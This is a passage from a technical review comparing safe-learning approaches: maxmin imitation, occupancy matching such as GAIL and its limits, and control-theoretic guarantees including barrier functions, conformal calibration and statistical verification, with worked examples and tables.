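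The bound also assumes that the solver always finds the best policy. Huang and colleagues extend it to approximate solvers by adding an error term, but only if the solver's error is guaranteed to stay below a small limit. An approximate solver never rejects consistent weights, but it may miss a policy that beats the expert and so accept weights it should have rejected. These mistakes enlarge the adversary's set of weights and make the result more cautious.

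### The gridworld test

The expert for this test came from a 10-by-10 grid with equal amounts of four types of terrain. Huang and colleagues drew the reward for each type at random between −0.5 and 0, and gave the goal a reward of 10. They computed a maxmin policy for a 50-by-50 grid in which a fifth type of terrain covered a fifth of the cells. The margin ε was 0.5 and the discount factor was 0.95. The algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds, and the final policy was a mixture of the last 2,500 policies, although the theorem applies to a mixture of all of them.

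Over 100 runs, the maxmin policy never entered the fifth terrain. It divided its steps among the four familiar terrain types in about the same proportions as the expert. The baseline, which used the true rewards for the familiar types and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth, sometimes crossed the fifth terrain.

The agent avoids the fifth terrain because of how the set of reward functions is built. No policy in the small grid could visit that terrain, so its weight could be as low as −1. In the displayed example, the four familiar terrains had rewards of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. Without discounting, one step on the fifth terrain could therefore reduce the total reward as much as ten steps on the terrain with the smallest penalty. A simpler baseline that gave every unfamiliar terrain the lowest possible reward would probably have avoided it too, and the random baseline does not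 show how much the maxmin calculation adds to that rule. Huang and colleagues also selected only maps on which the goal remained reachable under every consistent reward function, so the test excludes cases where caution would have kept the agent from its goal.

When each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction, the maxmin policy kept further from the fifth terrain. It still entered it occasionally, but much less often than the baseline. A low weight discourages visits without forbidding them, and random moves can make some visits unavoidable.

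*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) had already tested this kind of situation in a gridworld called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward function for a world of grass and dirt, and the robot then enters a world that also contains lava. The method infers a probability distribution over the rewards the designer might have meant and uses it to plan cautiously. Huang and colleagues consider their own approach arguably more robust because it needs no such distribution, and suggest that the earlier method may be too pessimistic because it takes the worst case separately for each step or trajectory. Their gridworld test was easier in one respect, because the agent's feature list included the unfamiliar terrain, so somebody had to know in advance that this type existed. In the harder Lavaland conditions, the robot had no feature for lava and still avoided it by reasoning from raw observations.

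### The cart-pole test

For the continuous task, Huang and colleagues modified the cart-pole from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated tasks, but kept its limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the current version, gives these limits as 2.4 units either side of the centre and 12 degrees from vertical. The cart starts within 0.05 units of the centre.

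A blue block covers positions from −1.2 to 0, and a yellow block covers positions from 0.6 to 1.8. Each block adds a reward or a penalty for every step the cart spends there, on top of the usual 1 point for keeping the pole up, but does not obstruct the cart. The gap between the blocks is 0.6 units wide, an eighth of the track. With the documented starting positions, about half of all runs begin just inside the blue block, so even a policy that avoids the block as well as possible would make a few visits to it.

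Expert A learned with only the blue block present, at −2 per step, and Expert B with only the yellow block, at +2 per step. The maxmin policies faced both blocks without knowing either reward. The plots show the following patterns:

| Policy | Blocks on the track | Where the cart spent its time |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | Roughly symmetric around the centre |
| Expert A | Blue | Shifted to the right |
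| Expert B | Yellow | Shifted to the right |
| Maxmin, given Expert A | Both | Narrow band slightly right of centre |
| Maxmin, given both experts | Both | Wider band, extending further right |

Huang and colleagues give no numerical summary of these occupancies, but the experts' scores give a rough estimate. Expert A averaged more than 450 points per run and Expert B more than 1,000. If runs stopped at about 500 steps, surviving earned at most 500 points. Expert A therefore lost fewer than 50 points to the blue block, so it spent fewer than 25 steps there, or at most 5 per cent of its time. Expert B earned more than 500 points from the yellow block, so it spent more than 250 steps there, or at least half its time. Both experts moved right, Expert A to avoid a penalty and Expert B to collect a reward.

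With Expert A alone, the maxmin policy kept mostly to the gap between the blocks. Huang and colleagues explain that Expert A avoided the blue block and the agent knew nothing about the yellow one. Expert A's example may have mattered less than their explanation suggests. It rules out reward functions that make the blue block very attractive, but the worst case depends on those that make the block harmful, which are still consistent with the example. An agent with no expert would also have had reason to avoid both blocks. The paper has no plot of such a policy, so it is unclear how much Expert A's example helped keep the agent in the gap.

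Adding Expert B widened the band. It shrank the set of consistent reward functions but left the track, the blocks and the dynamics unchanged. Expert B spent so much time on the yellow block that a large penalty there would have made it a poor expert, so reward functions with the largest penalties dropped out of the set. A reward of zero for the block remained possible, provided Expert B balanced the pole about as well as any policy could. Adding Expert B therefore removed the reason to avoid the yellow block but did not guarantee any gain from visiting it. This agrees with the researchers' interpretation that the agent learned the block was not harmful.

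More knowledge does not always widen a policy's range. If Expert B had stayed off the yellow block, the set of consistent reward functions might still have shrunk, but large penalties would have remained possible and the band would probably have stayed narrow. Each maxmin policy is robust, in the paper's sense, against its own set of reward functions, so the width of the band does not show which policy is more robust. Some training methods do, however, seek robustness through wide state coverage.

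### Limits of the plots

Because the plots show only position, a policy that holds the pole nearly upright could look the same as one that repeatedly recovers it from a steep lean. Failed runs also have little effect on the plots when the steps from all runs are counted together. To pass the researchers' validation, a policy had to fail fewer than five times in 100 runs. If four runs failed after 50 steps and the other 96 lasted 500, the failed runs would contribute only 0.4 per cent of the steps.

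The wider band also has more than one possible explanation, because the algorithm outputs a mixture of policies, and a mixture's occupancy is the average of its members' occupancies. The cart may travel over the whole band in each run, or different policies may keep it in different parts of the band. Plotting each run separately would distinguish these possibilities.

The maxmin plots come from 2,000 test runs, enough to keep sampling noise in the broad pattern small. But repeated tests of one trained policy do not measure how much the result would change if training started again. It could change because the solver was Q-learning from stored samples, which Huang and colleagues say does not necessarily find the best policy. For the same reason, the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to the cart. The supplement gives no margin ε, number of rounds or number of training repetitions for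 this experiment, and one conference reviewer thought that missing details made the results impossible to replicate. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works well on complex tasks with approximate solvers, but their evidence is one task with two added features. Another reviewer doubted that the method would scale to tasks with many more dimensions.

Two reviewers also objected to the word "safe" because in control and robotics it usually refers to avoiding dangerous states, including during training. One suggested "robustness to misaligned goals" instead, which describes the cart-pole result better. After learning from Expert B, there was less reason for the maxmin policy to avoid a block that ends 0.6 units from the right-hand limit of the track. That policy can be robust to a misjudged reward for the block and still run a greater risk of leaving the track.

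## The view that matching an expert's occupancy reproduces its behaviour

Huang and colleagues designed their maxmin policies to leave the expert's route whenever another route guaranteed more. Most imitation learning instead aims for a policy that behaves as the expert does, even though nobody has written down the expert's reward. Many researchers pursue this aim by matching occupancies, and their argument for doing so relies on the state-action occupancy. If two policies that depend only on the current state have the same state-action occupancy, they choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit and have the same expected cost under every cost function that adds up step by step.

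### Recovering a policy from its occupancy

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so its action probabilities π(a|s) are the same at every visit to s. Its occupancy is therefore d(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s), and in any state that it visits,

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

The two-state cart had a discounted occupancy of 0.141 at the edge. If the policy pushes towards the centre for 0.113 of this and outwards for the other 0.028, it pushes inwards at the edge with probability 0.113/0.141, or about 0.8. Any memoryless policy with the same occupancy of state-action pairs must push inwards there with the same probability.

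The correspondence also runs the other way: any non-negative numbers x(s, a) that satisfy the flow equation are the occupancy of some policy. Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes uses this relation to compute optimal policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove it for memoryless policies in general. They define π(a|s) as x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. With this policy, the flow equation becomes

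x(s, a) = π(a|s) [(1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The true occupancy of π satisfies the same equations, so the proof only has to show that they have a single solution. Take the difference between two solutions and add up its absolute values over all pairs. The starting terms cancel, and what remains is at most γ times the same total. Since γ is less than 1, the total must be zero.

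One can therefore search over occupancies instead of policies, which is often easier because the flow equation and the return are both linear in the occupancy.

### Experts with memory

Human experts seldom act on the current state alone. A driver who has just had a near miss, for example, may slow down for the next ten minutes. Laroche and colleagues prove that any policy with memory has the same discounted occupancy as some memoryless policy, provided the memory resets at the start of each run. In a finite task, the flow equation holds even for a policy with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Dividing d(s, a) by d(s) therefore gives a memoryless policy whose occupancy is d, by the correspondence theorem. Laroche and colleagues knew this finite version only from unpublished lecture notes, while other authors credit it to Puterman. Their proof extends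 to continuous states, and to tasks without discounting under a mild condition on the expected number of visits.

Syed and colleagues use the same construction to turn a mixture of policies into a single one, averaging the members' occupancies before dividing. Averaging the action probabilities instead would be wrong, because the members visit a state at different rates. Suppose a mixture draws one of two policies with equal chance. One spends 10 per cent of its time at the edge and always pushes inwards there, and the other spends 30 per cent there and always pushes outwards. The equivalent single policy pushes inwards at the edge with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5. The maxmin policies in the cart-pole experiment were mixtures of this kind, so in principle each has a memoryless equivalent with the same discounted occupancy.

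### Training by matching

Apprenticeship learning compares the learner with the expert on a list of features. Syed and colleagues write it as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a), the flow equation is a constraint, and the program maximises the smallest margin by which the learner's feature totals exceed the expert's. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, the program found a policy that achieved at least 95 per cent of the expert's return in about 10 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for the fastest earlier method. However, the program needs the transition probabilities.

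With one feature for every state-action pair, this method becomes occupancy matching. Each policy's normalised visits add up to one, so a learner that exceeds the expert on some pairs must fall short on others. The learner's smallest margin over the expert is therefore at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly. With a short feature list, many policies can have the same totals. If the list omits something the expert cares about, the learner may do as well as the expert on every listed feature and still behave differently.

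Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, connect occupancy matching to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour. In their analysis, the cost of a state-action pair rises when the learner visits it more often than the expert does and falls when the learner visits it less often, until the two occupancies agree. They prove that, if the method can choose any cost function without penalty, the policy trained on the resulting costs has exactly the expert's occupancy.

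However, exactly matching a finite set of demonstrations is undesirable because it rules out every state-action pair the expert's sample happened to miss. With two possible pushes, a cart-pole grid of 10,000 cells has 20,000 state-action pairs, and a demonstration of 50 steps covers at most 50 of them.

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, known as GAIL, therefore relaxes the match. In each round, the learner runs its current policy. A discriminator, the kind of classifier already used to compare two policies' visits, then updates its estimate D(s, a) of the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner takes a small training step with log D(s, a) as its cost. On the five-cell track, with actions left out, the best discriminator gives the learned policy costs of 0, −0.22, −0.69 and −1.61 in cells 1 to 4. In cell 5, which only the expert visits, the cost falls without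 limit. Costs are lowest on the right, where the expert spends more of its time, so training moves the learner to the right. With an ideal discriminator, the procedure reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true costs. On the cart-pole and two other classic tasks, GAIL always outperformed behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions, and two apprenticeship methods with linear costs. On the larger tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, which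 used a reaching arm.

These scores measure return, so they test only indirectly whether the occupancies match. The demonstrators were trained networks, which are easier to match than people, who have memory and changing habits.

### The total-variation guarantee

An approximate match still limits the difference in cost. Let p be the expert's normalised state-action occupancy and q the learner's, and let c(s, a) be the cost of a step. As Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, write for rewards, the difference between two discounted totals is a weighted sum of the differences in occupancy:

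difference in cost = Σ [q(s, a) − p(s, a)] c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Suppose every step costs between 0 and C. The sum is largest when the cost is C wherever the learner has more visits than the expert and 0 everywhere else. The learner's excess visits add up to the total variation e, so

|difference in cost| ≤ eC / (1 − γ).

With e = 0.01, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so the learner's cost differs from the expert's by at most 1 per cent of that maximum.

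The same bound holds for every cost function in the range, including costs nobody considered during training. This is the strongest argument for matching occupancy when the expert's reward is unknown. For behavioural cloning, the corresponding bound divides the average error in the actions by (1 − γ)², because errors can compound.

However, the guarantee limits only the absolute difference in cost, which can be large compared with a careful expert's cost. If the expert's discounted cost is 0.1, the learner's could be 1.1, eleven times as much. The bound also assumes that both policies have the same dynamics, starting states and discount, and that e is known. In practice, e is hard to measure because sampling noise alone can far exceed the 0.01 in the example when the grid is fine. GAIL's training objective limits e only indirectly, through the standard inequality e ≤ √(2 × JS), where JS is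 the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats. Guaranteeing that e is at most 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.00005.

### Missing actions and unvisited states

The theorem applies only when the occupancy covers actions as well as states. For example, suppose a run starts in each of three cells in a ring with equal probability. A policy that always moves clockwise and one that always moves anticlockwise both spend a third of their time in each cell, so their state occupancies are identical even though they never choose the same action.

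The cost guarantee fails in the same way if a cost depends on the action. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives an example with two cooperating players and three states. The expert pair earns an average of ⅔ per step, while another pair with the same state occupancy loses 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, their discounted returns differ by about 167.

Including actions in the match solves this problem, but a video of an expert may not show them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) instead matches the frequency of each move from one state to the next. That would distinguish the two policies on the ring, but not two actions that lead to the same next state using different amounts of energy. The cart-pole plots of Huang and colleagues contain even less information because they show only position.

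Matching the expert's state-action occupancy exactly does not determine how the policy acts in states the expert never visits, because recovering the policy there means dividing zero by zero. Ho and Ermon describe the correspondence between policies and occupancies as one-to-one, but this is strictly true only if the policy visits every state. For example, an expert that always keeps the cart at the centre has the same occupancy as a policy that acts identically there but would push outwards at the edge. The difference does no harm in the original task, because neither policy reaches the edge. It matters once a gust of wind, a new starting position or another player can put the cart there.

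### Different trajectories with the same occupancy

The result on memory guarantees a memoryless policy with the expert's average visits, but the two policies can combine those visits into very different runs. Laroche and colleagues show that the memoryless policy can produce any finite stretch of behaviour the original can produce. The reverse does not hold, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy perfectly may do things in a single run that the expert never does.

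Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that a memoryless policy can match an expert's occupancy but have a different spread of returns, even in a task of three steps. In the following example, a run moves with equal probability to state A, which gives a reward of 1, or to state B, which gives none. Both lead to state C, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. The expert takes the unrewarded action after A and the rewarded action after B, so every run has a return of 1. A memoryless policy's choice in C cannot depend on whether the run came through A or B. If it matches the expert's occupancy, it takes each action half the time, and its runs have returns of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼.

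The average return is still 1, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of returns is 0.5. Half of all runs end one unit away from the expert's return, whatever the action probabilities in C. If the return measured wear on a machine that breaks at 2 units, the expert would never break the machine, but the matching policy would break it in a quarter of its runs.

To fix this, Lazzati and Metelli add the reward collected so far to the state. A policy that depends on the step number, the state and this running total can reproduce the expert's distribution of returns exactly. In the example, the total in C differs according to whether the run came through A or B. Adding the total makes the table of states larger. If every history gives a different total, the number of totals grows exponentially with the length of the run, so they round each step's reward to a multiple of a small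 number θ. The error from rounding is at most Hθ for a run of H steps. With 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and θ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1, and the policy must distinguish up to about 100,000 totals.

This remedy requires a known reward, which ordinary occupancy matching does not, and it preserves only the distribution of the total reward. If an expert never stays at the edge for more than three steps in a row, reproducing that habit would require adding a count of those steps to the state. Putting the whole history into the state would preserve every pattern, because the occupancy of each history would then give the probability of that trajectory. But each history would count as a separate state, and a realistic set of demonstrations would cover hardly any of them. How well matching reproduces behaviour therefore depends on which parts of the history someone decides beforehand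 to include in the state.

### Faults in the demonstrations

Closely matching an expert's occupancy also reproduces its mistakes. The total-variation guarantee limits how far the learner's cost can be above or below the expert's, so if the expert's discounted cost is 20 and the bound is 1, the learner's cost cannot be below 19. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, call this a weakness of GAIL and point out that even professional basketball teams lose the ball about 14 times a game.

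Demonstrations often come from several people, and the learner matches their average. If 80 per cent of the steps come from a careful demonstrator who never enters the hazard set and 20 per cent from a careless one who spends 10 per cent of the time there, a learner that matches the average perfectly spends 2 per cent of its time in the hazard set. Wu and colleagues ask people to score some state-action pairs with the probability that each came from an optimal policy, and their methods use these scores to give probable mistakes less weight. In the example, a score of zero for every pair in the hazard set would remove those visits from the target. This works only if the scorers recognise the mistakes. They need not be able to perform the task, but they need knowledge that the demonstrations do not contain.

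Syed and colleagues used a different kind of outside knowledge. For driving on a simulated three-lane road, they assumed that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, but not how much each matters. They tested two algorithms on three flawed experts. One drove fast but collided with other cars about once a second. The other two drove slowly, and each avoided either collisions or leaving the road, but not both. The table gives average discounted returns over 10,000 random weightings of the three features.

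| Expert | Expert's return | Repeated reweighting of features | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both algorithms improved on every expert, which was possible because they did not have to match how often the experts visited each state. One did clearly better than the other, although they have the same theoretical guarantee. An engineer who trusts the list of good and bad features more than the demonstrator therefore has reason to give up matching. Matching makes the most sense when the demonstrator is good in ways that nobody can list.

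### Matched policies that other players can exploit

Everything so far assumes that the learner's surroundings do not respond to its policy, but other players can. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extends GAIL to several interacting agents. Bergerault and colleagues (2026) study what a perfect match guarantees in such a setting when the experts are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing policy alone. They measure the learned policies by the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by such a change.

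Learned policies can match the experts' state-action occupancies exactly and still have a Nash gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the same rate as the largest possible gap. This can happen because matching occupancies doesn't constrain what a policy does in states the experts never visit. Suppose two expert drivers share a narrow bridge, and each waits its turn because the other would refuse to give way to a driver who pushed in. Nobody pushes in during the demonstrations, so the refusal never appears in the data. A learned driver may match every recorded visit and still give way when challenged. If both learned drivers keep taking turns, they get the same return as the experts, and the total-variation guarantee holds. But once one driver discovers that it gains by pushing in, it can take the other into states the demonstrations never covered.

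Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is zero if the experts visit every state and the learner matches their actions as well as their states. The first condition is demanding because experts who play well usually avoid large parts of a game. They also bound the gap when each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. In that case it is at most 2nε / (1 − γ)², where n is the number of players and ε is the largest average error in any one player's action probabilities. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 400, twice the largest gap possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require an error of at most 0.000025.

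## The view that safety must be shown for every permitted trajectory

Control theorists usually begin a safety analysis with the states an expert never reached, where matching the expert's visits does not determine what a policy does. In their view, a system is safe if no combination of permitted start and disturbance can lead it into the hazard set. The designer decides in advance what is permitted, for example every start within half a metre of the centre and every gust up to a certain force. Past visit frequencies are weak evidence of safety in this sense. A controller that leaves the track in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test runs without leaving it, and the occupancy counted from those runs would then be zero in every hazard state.

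### Invariant sets and regions of attraction

A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) describes forward invariance as a dominant definition of safety in control theory. To prove a system safe, an engineer looks for a forward-invariant set that contains all the permitted starts and none of the hazard states. This set is usually smaller than the set of all states outside the hazard. For example, a car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed will hit it whatever the driver does, so the invariant set has to exclude that state even though the car has not yet crashed.

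The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target. For example, if a quantity x changes at the rate −x + x³, it returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1 and diverges from any start below −1 or above 1. Settling at the target does not guarantee safety, because a pole can swing past its limit on the way back to upright. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) therefore look for an ellipsoid that lies within the permitted states and on which a function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, falls at every step. The ellipsoid contains the states where this function is at most 1. Since the function can only fall, a trajectory that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there and converges to the target.

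### The barrier inequality

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller has to choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant (the general version allows any suitable increasing function of h). Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. As the system approaches the boundary, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and on the boundary h may not fall at all. If the inequality holds throughout a run, h after t seconds is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality.

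Consider a car x metres from a wall, driving towards it at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = x − v²/10.

If u is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then h changes at the rate −v − vu/5. With α = 1 per second, the barrier inequality becomes

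u ≤ −5 + 5h/v.

At 10 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | At most 0: the car may hold its speed |
| 14 m | 4 | At most −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |
| 8 m | −2 | None: the car can no longer stop in time |

The distance x alone would not work as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v regardless of any braking at that moment, so the driver could not use the inequality to decide when to start braking.

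A common design uses the inequality to filter another controller's commands. If a learned policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the car is 14 metres from the wall, the filter raises this to 3 m/s², the least braking that satisfies the inequality. It leaves a proposal of 4 m/s² unchanged. A policy that brakes early and one that brakes at the last permitted moment would therefore have very different occupancies over distance and speed, although neither could hit the wall.

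### Safe imitation with different trajectories

Cosner and colleagues tested whether a learned controller could learn this kind of safety from an expert without copying its trajectories. One task was to keep an inverted pendulum inside an ellipse of angles and velocities that reached 45 degrees from upright, and the other was to keep a simplified car on an oval track. The experts were barrier-based controllers that knew the exact state and kept a safety margin for errors. The learned controllers were neural networks with about 3.4 million parameters, trained by behavioural cloning on camera images. The pendulum network also received the pendulum's angular velocity.

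The training examples came from the boundary of the safe set, at intervals of 0.01 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the car. A trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary, so the learned controller has to resemble the expert there but can behave differently inside. In simulation, the learned controllers' trajectories differed visibly from the expert's but stayed in the safe set from every start tested. The smallest value of h was 0.028 for the pendulum and 0.030 for the car. Because h is not a distance and the two tasks define it differently, these values do not show which system came closer to failure.

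The controllers took such different paths that they must have visited states with different frequencies, although Cosner and colleagues did not compute occupancies. The result shows that a learned policy can be as safe as the expert without matching the expert's occupancy.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the theorem behind it. The theorem covers all future time, but most of the test runs lasted one second for the pendulum and three for the car. In the model used, a pendulum released at rest near upright and left alone tilts only about half as far again in one second, so such short runs could miss a slow drift towards the boundary. The theorem also guarantees a slightly larger set than the original one. With the pendulum's settings, the guarantee is

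h ≥ −E²/4,

where E combines the network's error on the training examples with the amount its output can change between an example and a nearby state. If E were 0.2, h could fall to −0.01. For the car, Cosner and colleagues chose constants that were probably much smaller than the proof requires, because the required values are hard to estimate and would probably make the controller too cautious. The car's safety in the tests is therefore an experimental result without a proof behind it.

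Yin and colleagues found that safety and close imitation can conflict. Their training objective rewards both copying the expert accurately and enlarging the ellipsoid on which the controller is proven safe. On a vehicle-steering task, putting more weight on the ellipsoid raised the determinant that describes its size from 543 to 663. Volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the ellipsoid grew by about 10 per cent, but the simulated steering and the vehicle's path moved further from the expert's. For a model aircraft, both learned controllers had larger regions of proven safety than the expert they imitated.

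### Learning among certified controllers

Another approach gives the learning algorithm only safe choices. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. The policy chose among lists of gains, the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts to each error, rather than setting the thrust directly. Every list gave a stable controller. If every choice keeps the same set invariant, the algorithm can explore even at random without leaving that set.

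Tsai and colleagues compared the trained policy with two versions of it that sometimes chose at random and with a fully random policy, in 40 ten-second runs each. None of the 160 runs violated a limit on attitude, position or velocity. For all four policies, the mean peak pitch was between 0.170 and 0.174 radians (about 10 degrees), and the worst peak was between 0.314 and 0.328 radians. But the trained policy changed gains an average of 27 times per run, compared with 987 for the random one, and earned a higher reward. They conclude that safety came mainly from the set of available controllers and efficiency from learning.

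Tsai and colleagues' proof does not cover switches between controllers. It uses a separate Lyapunov function, and so a separate invariant ellipsoid, for each list of gains. Suppose one controller keeps the state inside ellipses twice as wide as they are tall, and another keeps it inside ellipses twice as tall as they are wide. From a point 2 units to the side, the second controller could take the state almost 4 units up, and a switch to the first could then take it almost 8 units to the side. Badly timed switches would drive the state outwards even though each controller is stable on its own. A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every list of gains would rule this out, but they do not show that one exists. The evidence that switching is safe therefore comes from the simulation. The hardest test was the random policy, which had no failures in 40 runs. At 95 per cent confidence,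 that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent.

### Errors in the model

A more general objection is that all these proofs apply to a model of the system. If the brakes in the earlier example can slow the car by only 4 m/s², a car that reaches the boundary at 10 m/s will brake fully and still hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. An engineer can replace v²/10 with v²/8 so that the car starts braking earlier. This restores the guarantee only if the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s². Yin and colleagues do not allow for model error. Their pendulum model replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, although the permitted angles reach 2.5 radians, where the angle is about four times its sine.

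Calibration replaces an assumed bound on the error with a measured one. The controller runs many times, and the engineer records the largest gap between predicted and actual motion in each run. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then takes one of the highest of these values as the margin r. If future runs come from the same distribution, most of them will stay below it. The robust barrier inequality is

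predicted dh/dt + αh ≥ r × ‖∇h‖,

where ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h, so the controller must leave more room where a small error in motion would change h a lot.

A new margin changes the controller, which then visits different states, where the model may be wrong by a different amount. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must stay out of the hazard set, x < 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model gets the direction wrong. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which moves x away from the hazard, so every run is safe. In 90 per cent of two-second runs, the model error stays below 1.34. With 1.34 as the margin and α = 0.5, the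 new barrier controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x near the hazard, which is meant to push x up. At x = 0.5 the input is 1.09, but x actually falls at about 1.6 per second, and the system enters the hazard set with probability one.

Their remedy is to update the margin in rounds and add an allowance for the change of controller. If r is the current margin and q the high-ranking error measured with it, the next margin r′ must satisfy

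r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With r = 2, q = 2.2 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is 2.29. Choosing κ still requires knowledge of how sensitive the real system is to changes in state and control, or an estimate that lowers the confidence in the result. The theoretical bound behind it also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

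Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 calibration runs per round. They aimed for a 90 per cent chance that a run's model error would stay within the margin, at 95 per cent confidence. These settings make q the third-largest error observed. In separate test runs, the error stayed within the margin 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.2 per cent when each new margin was simply the last measured error and 66.8 per cent when they calibrated only once. The results show that the updates keep the margin valid, but not that they prevent collisions, because all three methods avoided every obstacle in every run.

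### Statistical verification

A proof also needs a limit on disturbances. Normally distributed noise has no limit, and a large enough push can overpower any motor of limited strength. If the chance of leaving the safe set is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance of leaving it at least once is about 5 per cent over 500 steps and 63 per cent over 10,000. Under such noise, an engineer can usually guarantee only a probability of staying safe for a stated time.

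Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, estimate this probability by sampling. Each scenario combines a random start from a chosen region with a random sequence of disturbances. If the neural policy breaks a limit or falls short of a promised reward in any sampled scenario, they add that scenario to the training set and train again. Once the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat. They finally certify, with 99 per cent confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. In a simple version of the test with a fixed number of samples, this would take 459 successes in a row. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence would take about 4.6 million.

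They began with the region in which a linear controller was provably safe for a linear model. The verified region became 6.14 times as large for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, the average axis grew by about 57 per cent in both cases, and the ratios differ mostly because the cart-pole has four coordinates and the quadrotor twelve. Four policies were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, three of them with added terms or structures meant to improve safety or stability. These policies broke limits in 7 to 20 per cent of scenarios in the enlarged cart-pole region and 15 to 54 per cent in the enlarged quadrotor region. Their average returns had levelled off at similar values during training, so the returns did not reveal these differences.

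On a real quadrotor in the wind of a powerful fan, the mathematically certified linear controller failed, while the statistically verified neural policies completed the course. The linear controller's proof was valid for its model, but the real drone and fan did not match that model. Statistical certificates have a similar weakness. A policy verified only in the small initial region could not stabilise the real cart-pole, and neither of the two quadrotor policies from that stage finished the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues suggest that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for real hardware. However, the policies with larger regions had also trained for longer, which may explain the difference.

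The five studies therefore offer guarantees of different kinds:

| Study | Guarantee | Period covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Certain | Unlimited | The linear model is exact |
| Cosner and colleagues | Certain, for an enlarged safe set | Unlimited | Known limits on the network's errors |
| Tsai and colleagues | Certain for one fixed list of gains | Unlimited | The quadcopter model is exact |
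| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | At least 90% of runs safe, with 95% confidence (maze) | 12 seconds | A valid limit on how model error changes with the controller |
| Curcio and colleagues | At most 1% of scenarios fail, with 99% confidence | One run of fixed length | Real conditions resemble the sampled scenarios |

### Hazards that nobody has listed

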